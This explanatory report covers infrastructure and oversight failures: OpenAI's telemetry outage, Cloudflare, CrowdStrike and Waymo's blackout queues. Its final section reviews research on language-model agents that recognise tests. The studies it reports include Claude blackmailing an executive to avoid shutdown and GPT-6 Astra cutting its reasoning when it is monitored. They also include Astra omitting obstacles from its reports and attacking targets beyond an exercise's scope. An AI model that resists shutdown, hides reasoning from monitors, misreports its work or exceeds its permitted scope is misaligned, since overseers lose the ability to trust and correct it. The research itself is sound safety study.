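Monitoring had strained an OpenAI cluster before. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) describes a cluster that ran into trouble after it passed about 1,000 nodes. Two monitoring tools queried the API servers from every node by default, causing the servers to read more than 500 megabytes a second from their database. Engineers made the tools query less often, and the load returned to normal.

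By 2021, when OpenAI published *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes*, it was trying to avoid any program that ran on every node and contacted the API servers. If every node needed updates, the post recommended an intermediary that fetches the data and keeps a copy for the nodes. Both posts concern research clusters, so the staff who deployed the 2024 service may not have known about this advice.

Telemetry also uses computing power continuously, even when nothing goes wrong. CNCF's *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50% and Freed 30,000 Cores*, a case study from the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, reports that OpenAI processes more than nine petabytes of logs a day. An engineer found that the log collector was checking a file's size every time a program wrote to it. Changing one setting halved the collector's processor use and freed 30,000 cores. Before the change, the busiest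 machines limited the collector's processor time, which made it drop logs.

### Why nobody saw the damage, and why the repair was slow

Each node kept a cache of recent DNS answers, so programs could still find one another after the API servers failed. The cached addresses expired over the next 20 minutes. In the first clusters to receive the change, the last addresses would have expired at about 3:11, just before the first alerts. If the rollout went at a steady pace, it had reached about three quarters of the clusters by then. Once the caches were empty, programs sent many more queries to the DNS servers, which put even more load on the control plane.

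Mauskop doubts one part of OpenAI's explanation, because a Kubernetes DNS server needs the API servers when it starts but can then answer from its own memory. Render's engineers learned this in January 2022, when they restarted overloaded control-plane machines that also ran their DNS servers. The DNS servers could not start, and programs that had still been working began to fail.

Mauskop suspects that OpenAI also ran DNS on control-plane machines and that either the overload or the attempted repair restarted them. This is an inference from the write-up, but the engineering blog ahmet.im also questions why OpenAI's DNS servers did not keep giving out old addresses. After its own incident, Render moved its DNS servers to the data plane. In May 2024 a telemetry service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes at once, but programs on the data plane kept running.

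The obvious repair at OpenAI was to remove the new service. Engineers needed the control plane to do that, but they couldn't access it because the API servers were overloaded. They simultaneously tried shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the API servers to stop new requests, and adding API server capacity.

When load grows as n², shrinking a cluster helps more than adding servers. Halving the number of nodes cuts the load to a quarter, while doubling the servers only halves the load on each. In the 5,000-node example, engineers would need to either increase server capacity more than eightfold or cut the cluster to about 1,700 nodes. At OpenAI, the three efforts together eventually restored enough access to remove the service. Some clusters then took longer to recover because many programs restarted and downloaded their files at the same time.

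### Two other monitoring failures

Monitoring made an existing failure worse in the outage of 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which put duplicate entries into a file that helps Cloudflare recognise bots. The file then exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that read it crashed. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages, and most traffic took about three hours to return to normal.

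Cloudflare's debugging and observability systems automatically added extra information to each unhandled error. With so many errors, this used a lot of processor time and slowed Cloudflare's responses. The monitoring had used little processor time while errors were rare, but it used much more just when the network had the least spare capacity.

CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 came from a faulty update, not from load. The company sells a security sensor that monitors computers for attacks and can block them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, where it can observe every program that starts and every file that changes. But a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, the update sent more than 8 million Windows systems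 into repeated restarts.

The sensor used detection rules that CrowdStrike sent out separately from the sensor's code. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. At first this did no harm, because every rule of this type accepted anything in the last field. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, which was past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

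CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they too accepted any value in the last field. The program that checked new rules assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 values. Microsoft certified each new version of the sensor with the rules current at the time, but CrowdStrike could send out later rules without repeating the certification. The company has since corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of the list, started releasing new rules in stages, and let customers choose when to receive them.

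### What OpenAI promised, and what would have helped

After the outage, OpenAI committed to five measures: phased rollouts, tests that deliberately cause faults, emergency access to the control plane, separation of the data plane from the control plane, and faster recovery. Its later incident reports give only partial evidence of its progress.

The change reached every OpenAI cluster in 29 minutes. In the slower, staged rollouts described on ahmet.im, engineers update one region at a time and wait 30 to 60 minutes between batches. OpenAI's cached addresses expired sooner than that, so the failure would probably have appeared in the first batch if it included a large cluster. Monitoring the API servers, which OpenAI also promised to do, would have revealed the problem sooner. However, Surfing Complexity points out that a slow rollout produces a weaker signal at each step, which can make it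 harder to connect a fault with the change that caused it.

OpenAI said all changes to infrastructure configuration would go through phased rollouts. Its *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), published after a smaller outage in July 2025, listed stronger tests for major control-plane changes as complete and a "circuit breaker" to stop large unintended changes as still in progress.

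Three incidents in 2026 suggest that the protections remained incomplete:

- On 2 June, a configuration rollout made an internal service open connections to a shared system over and over, which used up capacity that other services needed. OpenAI (2026) promised stronger rollout controls and canary deployments, which try a change on a small part of the system first.
- On 14 July, a routing change sent too much web traffic to too few machines. OpenAI (2026) again promised better controls on gradual rollouts.
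- On 25 July, an incompatible configuration disrupted several products. Engineers removed it, but an automated deployment put it back. OpenAI (2026) promised longer testing and monitoring, to catch such problems before a change reaches all users.

Telemetry caused none of these outages. But the one on 2 June resembled the 2024 outage because, in both, a configuration change overloaded a component that many services shared.

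Kubernetes can give some requests priority over others. ahmet.im describes this setup at its author's employer, where requests from administrators rank above those from automated programs, so engineers have a better chance of getting through during an overload. It leaves open whether OpenAI used this feature and whether it would have protected the API servers.

A telemetry service could also limit itself, as TCAS does. But if the load from each request grows with n, the time between requests must grow with n² to keep the total load constant. In the invented example, a node that sends a request once a minute in a 1,000-node cluster could send one only every 25 minutes in a 5,000-node cluster. The intermediary that OpenAI recommended in 2021 is a better solution. It would fetch the full list once a minute for all nodes, reading 100,000 records instead of 500 million, though it adds a component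 that can fail.

OpenAI committed to rate-limiting the resources a cluster needs when it starts, which would help with the rush of downloads during recovery. None of its commitments limited what a telemetry service may request.

**Separate failure domains.** A failure domain is the set of components that a single fault can disable together. OpenAI promised to separate its data plane from its control plane and to test whether the data plane can run longer without the control plane. Render's experience in May 2024 is good evidence for this approach. OpenAI's later incident reports do not show whether it finished the work.

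Monitoring also needs to be isolated from failures in the system it monitors. In October 2021 the gaming platform Roblox was offline for 73 hours. Its telemetry depended on Consul, the system its programs used to find one another, and Consul had failed. Roblox (2022) reports that this severely hampered the diagnosis. Engineers first suspected faulty hardware and then heavy traffic, and replaced machines before they found the real causes. Roblox has since stopped its telemetry from relying on the systems it monitors.

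Separating monitoring from the system it monitors does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. Cloudflare hosts its public status page entirely outside its own network, but the page went down by coincidence during the November outage. Some engineers took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both.

After the outage, OpenAI promised a "break-glass" mechanism that would let engineers reach the API servers under any circumstances. Six months later, in June 2025, an operating-system update cut many of its machines off from the network, and OpenAI reported that recovery took longer because it lacked break-glass tools for restoring their connections. The incident shows that OpenAI still lacked emergency tools for another basic failure, but not that it broke its promise about the API servers, because the missing tools would have repaired individual machines.

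Cloudflare has published more about its progress. Its *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed during two outages. By May 2026, it had set up backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 people. These backups also need protection, because an intruder could use them to bypass the normal controls.

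**Telemetry that shuts itself off** would have addressed OpenAI's lockout most directly, because it stops sending requests without an engineer having to remove it. One method is to double the wait after each failed request. In the 5,000-node example, four failures in a row would increase the wait to 16 minutes and reduce the load from 833 to 52 per cent of capacity. That would take about 15 minutes, so the API servers might recover before the last cached addresses expired.

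OpenAI did not include this among its five commitments. Before 2021, queries from a dashboard tool kept crashing its monitoring database, and its engineers fixed the problem with a related safeguard, a time limit on the queries. After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to stop error reports from overwhelming its systems, but its May 2026 account of completed work does not mention that promise.

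If telemetry shuts off automatically, nobody may notice that it has stopped. In November 2025, OpenAI left out a setting while reorganising its software, and one service stopped recording some of the audit logs that customers use to see who changed their accounts and access keys. OpenAI (2026) reports that it had no alert for a fall in the number of records, and that a second fault had disrupted its other monitoring. Customers alerted the company to the problem in February 2026. It could rebuild some records from other data, but it could never recover who had made each change.

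OpenAI now checks for unexpected drops in the number of audit records. A telemetry service that shuts itself off needs a similar check, and it should send engineers a small signal when it pauses. The signal should not travel through the API servers, since they may have caused the pause. Each node can store its measurements in the meantime and send them gradually once the load has fallen.

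## Waymo in the San Francisco power cut: cars that waited for a human check

A year after OpenAI's telemetry overloaded its servers, driverless taxis in San Francisco overloaded the people they relied on for checks. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped and blocked streets. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some cars stopped short of a junction with their hazard lights blinking, while others stood in the middle as drivers swerved around them.

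### Why the cars waited

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes it first requests confirmation that it can go from a remote assistant, a worker in a distant office. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had just begun deploying its cars.

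Remote assistants do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. So few assistants can be enough because an answer normally takes only seconds. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and that the car usually resolves the question before anyone answers.

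At a dark signal, however, the request can be a blocking check. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, that its cars wait for an answer so that they don't cross when they shouldn't. The two accounts are probably compatible. Many questions no longer need an answer once the scene changes, for example when a parked van drives off, but a signal without power stays dark while the car waits.

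Some signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for human checks rose far above their usual volume and responses slowed. The sun had set a few minutes earlier, so darkness may have made the junctions harder to interpret, though Waymo does not give a reason for the timing. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

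Waymo counted more than 7,000 crossings of dark signals by its cars that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved a wait of two minutes or more.

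### What happened on the streets

A small share of bad crossings was enough to disrupt emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

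The backlog does not explain all the problems, because firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo out of the way, more than two hours before requests surged. The city also cautions that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that its staff were too busy to record every incident.

Emergency dispatchers had to call a Waymo hotline to get a stalled car moved, and a queue formed there too. They made 31 calls lasting more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests. OpenAI's engineers had faced a similar problem when they needed the overloaded servers to remove the software that was overloading them.

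Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. Suspending service stops new rides but does not clear the cars already on the street.

### How a cheap check becomes a bottleneck

When cars send requests for unrelated reasons, a small team can serve a large fleet. Suppose the workers can clear 60 requests a minute, and an average of 20 arrive in normal conditions. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about √20, or 4.5. A minute with more than 60 requests would be about nine standard deviations above the average, which practically never happens. A manager who looked only at normal days might conclude that the team was three times as large as necessary.

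A power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to send a request. Suppose 100 now arrive each minute. The backlog grows by 100 − 60 = 40 a minute, so after ten minutes it is

10 × 40 = 400 requests

A car that joins the queue at that point waits 400/60 minutes, or 6 minutes 40 seconds. The wait passes two minutes just three minutes into the power cut. If arrivals fall back to 20 a minute once the backlog reaches 400, the workers need another ten minutes to clear it.

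The calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a car that is already waiting does not need to send another one. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that each send a request after every ten minutes of driving, the backlog would grow more slowly and level off at 400. The 600 cars still moving would send 60 requests a minute, which the workers could handle, but the other 400 would be standing still.

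Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some stationary robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Workers may therefore need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they could free a car that another car is still blocking.

### Shortening the queue

The table compares some responses using the same invented numbers and a constant rate of arrivals.

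| Response | Backlog after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 6 min 40 s |
| Half as many workers again (90 requests cleared a minute) | 100 | 1 min 7 s |
| Information that halves requests, sent at once | 0 | No queue |
| The same information, sent after five minutes | 150 | 2 min 30 s |

Waymo has chosen mainly to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there evidence that a dark signal is part of a wider failure. It has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. The alert matters because, as the last two rows show, the same message helps much less once a queue has formed.

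Extra staff would help with any surge, including an unforeseen one, but a team large enough to handle 100 requests a minute would be idle 80 per cent of the time on a normal day. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and, if necessary, brings in more or puts fewer cars on the road. At the March hearing, Waymo described a new system for handling the most urgent problems first, but declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

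A safe default would make waiting less harmful, though it would not shorten the queue. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with the remote workers. With a time limit, they could do the same when an answer is very late. But a car at the front of a lane may have to cross the junction to reach a safe place, and it is still waiting for confirmation that it can cross. Sending the request earlier, while the car can still pull over, would avoid this problem.

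### Whether fewer checks are safer

When Waymo removes a check, it also loses a chance to catch a mistake. Suppose the car's own decision is wrong with probability e, a worker corrects a share c of those mistakes, and a worker overturns a correct decision with probability w. On average, a check then prevents e × c mistakes and adds (1 − e) × w.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car is wrong once in 1,000 crossings, and that workers correct 90 per cent of its mistakes but overturn one correct decision in 2,000. Over 10,000 crossings, the workers prevent nine mistakes and add five. If better software makes the car wrong only once in 10,000 crossings, they prevent about one and still add five. The checks then do more harm than good, even without counting the delay they cause.

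Remote workers sometimes overturn a correct decision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had said its cars can reject bad advice, but this car acted on the wrong answer.

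We can learn little from one case about how often this happens, and the public cannot estimate e, c or w. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their cars receive remote help. A legal duty of human oversight, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, does not determine how often a car should wait for a person either.

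The calculation does favour keeping checks where the car is most likely to be wrong. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and misreading an officer's signal could cause a crash. A worker's answer is probably more useful there than at an empty junction where the traffic light is out. Marking a whole region as blacked out also carries a risk, because one wrong entry could mislead every car there at once.

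### What regulators have required

Waymo told the utilities commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking to address. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disagreed in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), saying regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Koopman's argument is stronger because an earthquake could also block roads and cut mobile networks, and a blackout marker reduces only one kind of request. The city asked the commission to require companies to have emergency plans and update them as their fleets grow.

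California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists these among them:

- Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.
- They must direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's electronic message.
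- They must report data on immobilised vehicles.
- The DMV may limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

The first rule deals directly with the hotline queue. The second could indirectly push companies to shorten the queue for their remote workers, because a car waiting for an answer cannot leave a zone in two minutes. The DMV's summary does not mention a limit on how long a car may wait for those workers. Some of the rules took effect at once, and the DMV is phasing in others.

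The DMV rules also distinguish remote drivers, who drive the car, from remote assistants, who only advise it. The law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the DMV dropped a plan to require permits for both. Assistants must meet training standards and hold a valid driver's licence, but they do not need a permit.

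California legislators considered regulating staffing directly. An early version of SB 1246 would have required at least one remote worker for every three cars, according to a legislative committee analysis. Applied to Waymo's whole fleet, that would mean about 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Another version, summarised by CalMatters, called for enough communications capacity to support the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, which would not help if there were too few people to answer. The bill that legislators eventually sent to the governor would require remote drivers to be in the United States and companies to tell cities where their cars are during a system-wide failure, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

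California will also penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, Moon reported in October (*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). The car that held up the ambulance would probably have drawn a penalty, but 30 minutes is a long time in a medical emergency.

No federal standards for remote assistance existed when Markey's office published its report. Markey promised a bill covering remote workers' location and qualifications, connection delay, and reporting. The reporting rules would do the most to expose a queue of requests. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American offices and 250 to those abroad, and the extra 100 milliseconds makes little difference when a car has been waiting for minutes. Workers in the United States can also give wrong answers, as the one in Michigan did.

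The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has moved away from broad oversight. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that on 26 June the agency withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for assessing driverless vehicles. The same day, it proposed requiring on-board systems to control a driverless car's brakes, which would rule out relying on a remote connection to stop the car. Its next proposal, described in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, concerns lamps and manual controls.

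On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but still provides more than half a million rides a week on other roads, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). A remote check may not have caught these mistakes, because a car sends a request only when its software registers some doubt. If these cars classified the road as open, they would not have sent one, and having more remote workers would not have helped.

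## Language-model agents that are told they are watched

Waymo's cars stood still because they had to wait for an observer's answer, but an agent built on a language model may change its behaviour just because its instructions mention an observer.

A language model's output depends on the text and images in its input and on its weights, the numbers set by training. An observer can therefore affect a run only if some sign of observation reaches the input, or if training has taught the model to associate situations like the current one with observers. Suppose an operator copies all messages in a team of agents to a log that the agents cannot read, without delaying any of them. The log is a neutral observer for that run. If the developers later train a model on the log, the next version may behave differently.

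An agent's input can contain several signs of observation. The system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, may mention monitoring. A check that blocks actions becomes visible when it blocks one. An implausible company name or an inbox containing only the five emails that matter suggests a test. In a team, one agent's remark that the task looks artificial becomes part of the other agents' input. If each of four agents independently had a 10 per cent chance of making such a remark, at least one would do so in 34 per cent of runs. For copies of the same model, the figure would probably be lower, because they tend to react to the same details.

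Training can have the same effect without any such sign. Public text includes many descriptions of AI safety tests, and a model trained on them may identify a similar scenario as a test.

### A hundred debates about consciousness

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo studied the most direct sign of observation, a notice in the system prompt. In April 2026 they ran 100 debates, each among four agents all running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each debate lasted ten rounds, producing 40 messages, and was about whether AI has consciousness. All four agents in a debate received the same prompt. Only the notice differed between debates, and each of its five versions appeared in 20 of them.

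The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. The researchers calculated how much this ratio changed from the first round to the last.

| What the notice told the agents | Average rise in the ratio | Average message length, in characters |
|---|---|---|
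| University researchers are observing, recording and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are under observation, with no university named | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI auditing system is observing you, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience, but nobody is observing or evaluating you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

The researchers used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the differences within them. For vocabulary, the result was F(4, 94) = 2.79, p = .031. If the notices made no difference, differences at least this large would appear in about 3 per cent of such experiments. The notices account for about 11 per cent of the variation in vocabulary between debates, as calculated from the F value.

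The evidence for a difference in message length was much stronger (F(4, 95) = 19.55, p < .001), but the difference was small. Agents with an audience wrote 31 to 41 more characters per message than the other groups, or about half a dozen words.

The emotional tone of the messages did not differ significantly. In a close reading, the researchers found the same philosophical positions, argued at similar depth, whether or not the notice mentioned observation. However, agents under observation often used numbered points and bold headings, while agents with no observer wrote more continuous first-person prose.

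### What the debates support

The overall result indicates that at least one notice affected vocabulary, but it doesn't show that being watched did. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only significant difference was between agents told that university researchers were observing them and agents told that those researchers were their audience (p = .034). The most important comparison, between university observers and no observer, showed a difference of 4.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If the true difference is that large, a new experiment with only those two notices would need about 40 debates in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

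Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also suggest that human observers affect the agents more than an AI auditor does. But the AI-auditor group did not differ significantly from any other group, so this is still a hypothesis to test in a larger experiment.

The vocabulary measure also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the length of the text. A writer might use 70 different words in a passage of 100 words but only 400 in a passage of 1,000, because words such as "the" and "is" are repeated. The ratio of different words to total words falls from 0.7 to 0.4, although the writer's vocabulary is the same. In the debates, the ratio would therefore rise if messages became shorter towards the end. The average lengths for whole debates differ too little to explain the result, but lengths within a debate could vary widely. The paper quotes a message from the seventh round that has 431 characters, about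 a third of the average. Comparing samples with the same number of words would remove the problem.

The paper is also inconsistent about its design. Its methods section describes the third notice in the table as an AI auditor, but its theory section describes it as another way of telling agents that nobody was watching. The paper reports that a repeat of the experiment produced almost identical averages for four of the notices, but two runs of 20 debates for each of those notices would make 160 debates, more than the study's total of 100.

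The experiment used one model and one topic, and the topic may have affected the result. The notice about university researchers said they would evaluate how the agents represented their own nature, which gave the agents a reason to write carefully about AI consciousness. The same notice might have no effect on a debate about an unrelated topic, such as parking fees. Most importantly, the agents had no opportunity to do anything harmful, so the experiment tested their style rather than their safety.

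OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its testing of the model, describes tests of similar notices in settings more relevant to safety. In one test, a notice that a monitor was reading the model's reasoning led Astra to write much less of it, which left the monitor with less evidence. In another, a similar notice made little difference. The results don't show how often Astra would misbehave without instructions, because the researchers had instructed it to misbehave in both tests.

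### Blackmail rates in "real" and "test" runs

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study of agentic misalignment, which means harmful actions that an AI agent takes on its own initiative to reach a goal or avoid replacement. In the study's best-known scenario, an agent with access to a fictional company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down that afternoon. The agent can try to prevent the shutdown by blackmailing the executive.

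In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real or a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

This difference in conduct is very large, but it does not prove that recognising the test prevented the blackmail. The researchers grouped the runs by what the model stated, not at random, so something else may have influenced both the statement and the action. For example, reasoning that took the threat of shutdown seriously might lead the model both to state that the scenario was real and to commit blackmail. The scenario was also artificial, since the researchers had designed it to leave the agent few harmless ways to reach its goal.

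A stronger test changes the recognition itself and leaves the scenario alone. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports. While a model runs, it represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers, v, that corresponds to a concept such as "this content is fake". In activation steering, they add or subtract some amount of it:

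new activations = old activations − k × v

A larger k suppresses the concept more strongly. When Anthropic suppressed concepts related to fake or suspicious content, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was in a test much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. Since the researchers changed only the activations, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the blackmail comparison. The evidence is still imperfect, because a direction rarely corresponds to exactly one concept, and subtracting it may disturb the model in other ways.

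Even with these concepts suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement. In a similar experiment, described in another Anthropic system card that Ivanov quotes, suppressing a direction that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations moderately increased misaligned behaviour.

### How often models recognise tests

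Most published rates count only voiced awareness, meaning runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test. The rate was about 13 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The rates for GPT-6 Astra, released a year later, varied greatly with the setting.

| Setting | Model | Runs with voiced awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
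| Apollo Research's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Simulated coding tasks at OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Simulated coding tasks at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Records of the real tasks behind the simulation | Several models | 0.76% |

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used six simulated settings designed to bring out deception and sabotage. In one of them, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a much lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given how often Astra recognised the tests.

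Counting only the cases where a model writes that it may be in a test probably understates the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations in transcripts from its behavioural tests. In about 29 per cent of them, it found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested, though the output did not mention this. This figure is also uncertain, since it depends on how well researchers can interpret activations.

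The trend continued in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work.

Mowshowitz interprets similar scores as a sign of decline, because tests probably become more misleading as models improve. This conclusion would follow if greater awareness of tests had raised the new model's scores, but the card's results do not show whether it did. The increase in omissions shows that a model can become more aware of tests and still do worse on some of them.

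### What this does to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a language model, much of the evidence comes from tests. The argument must therefore assume that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

Let t be the share of test runs in which the model concludes that it is in a test, and u the share of real tasks in which it wrongly concludes the same. Let A be its rate of harmful actions when it has reached that conclusion, and B the rate when it has not. If the situations are otherwise alike, then

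rate in tests = t × A + (1 − t) × B

rate in use = u × A + (1 − u) × B

Subtracting the first from the second gives

rate in use − rate in tests = (t − u) × (B − A)

The test results are misleading only if both bracketed terms are nonzero, which means that the model recognises tests more often than it mistakes real work for a test, and that it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

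Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of tests and mistakes 1 per cent of real tasks for tests. It acts harmfully once in 10,000 runs when it believes it is in a test, and once in 100 otherwise. Its developers would see about 6 harmful actions in 10,000 test runs, but its users would see about 99 in 10,000 real tasks. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the test rate more precisely, but that rate would still be far below the rate in real use.

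Developers can exclude runs in which the model's output mentions a possible test, but this leaves them with less evidence. If a model does nothing harmful in 300 independent runs, developers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If they discard half the runs, that limit rises to about 2 per cent. The remaining runs may also include some in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

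Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects more generally that if a model often recognises an audit and can then hide misaligned behaviour, developers would see a clean audit whether or not the model was misaligned. Redwood suggests measuring those abilities directly and using the results to decide how much weight to give an audit. A model that can rarely recognise a test can hardly adjust its behaviour to one, so its audit results deserve more trust. But a model might also recognise these measurements as tests and deliberately do badly on them.

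### The case that awareness makes little difference

A model can detect that it is being tested and still behave as it would elsewhere. A then equals B in the formula, and the tests are accurate no matter how often the model detects them.

OpenAI's results give some support to this view. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for GPT-6 Astra, a reduction of 53 per cent. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had said it was in a test, the reduction was 57 per cent. If Astra's lower count had come from behaving well whenever it wrote that it was in a test, the reduction should have been smaller on these tasks.

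However, this compares two models and does not measure how awareness changes the way either one behaves. It also cannot rule out unvoiced awareness, and there are few flags. Sonnet 4.5 supports this view better because it still compared well with earlier models after Anthropic suppressed part of its recognition.

Anthropic doubts that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive its testers, and suggests that recognising a test may make ethical principles more prominent in the model's processing. This explanation is reassuring about the model's aims, but it leaves the same gap in the safety case, because those principles would be less prominent in real work. Anthropic acknowledged that the effect was a problem even if its cause was harmless.

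OpenAI uses a broader term, "metagaming", for reasoning about graders, rewards and monitors, and likewise considers it harmless in itself. It studies metagaming partly because a model would need such reasoning to get around a safeguard, and because later models may stop putting that reasoning into words.

Awareness can also make conduct worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which the internet appeared to be accidentally reachable. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation.

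If Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, these runs overstate the danger. But a model can be wrong about this, and the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers incorrectly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then exceeded their permitted scope. In those cases the false belief caused damage outside a test, where u in the second equation is greater than zero and A is larger than B.

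The evidence doesn't support applying a single correction to every test result. The blackmail study and the steering experiments indicate that recognizing a test can improve a model's conduct, while the institute's exercises suggest that it may sometimes worsen it. Developers would have to estimate the effect for each model and kind of task, most directly through steering experiments.

### More realistic tests

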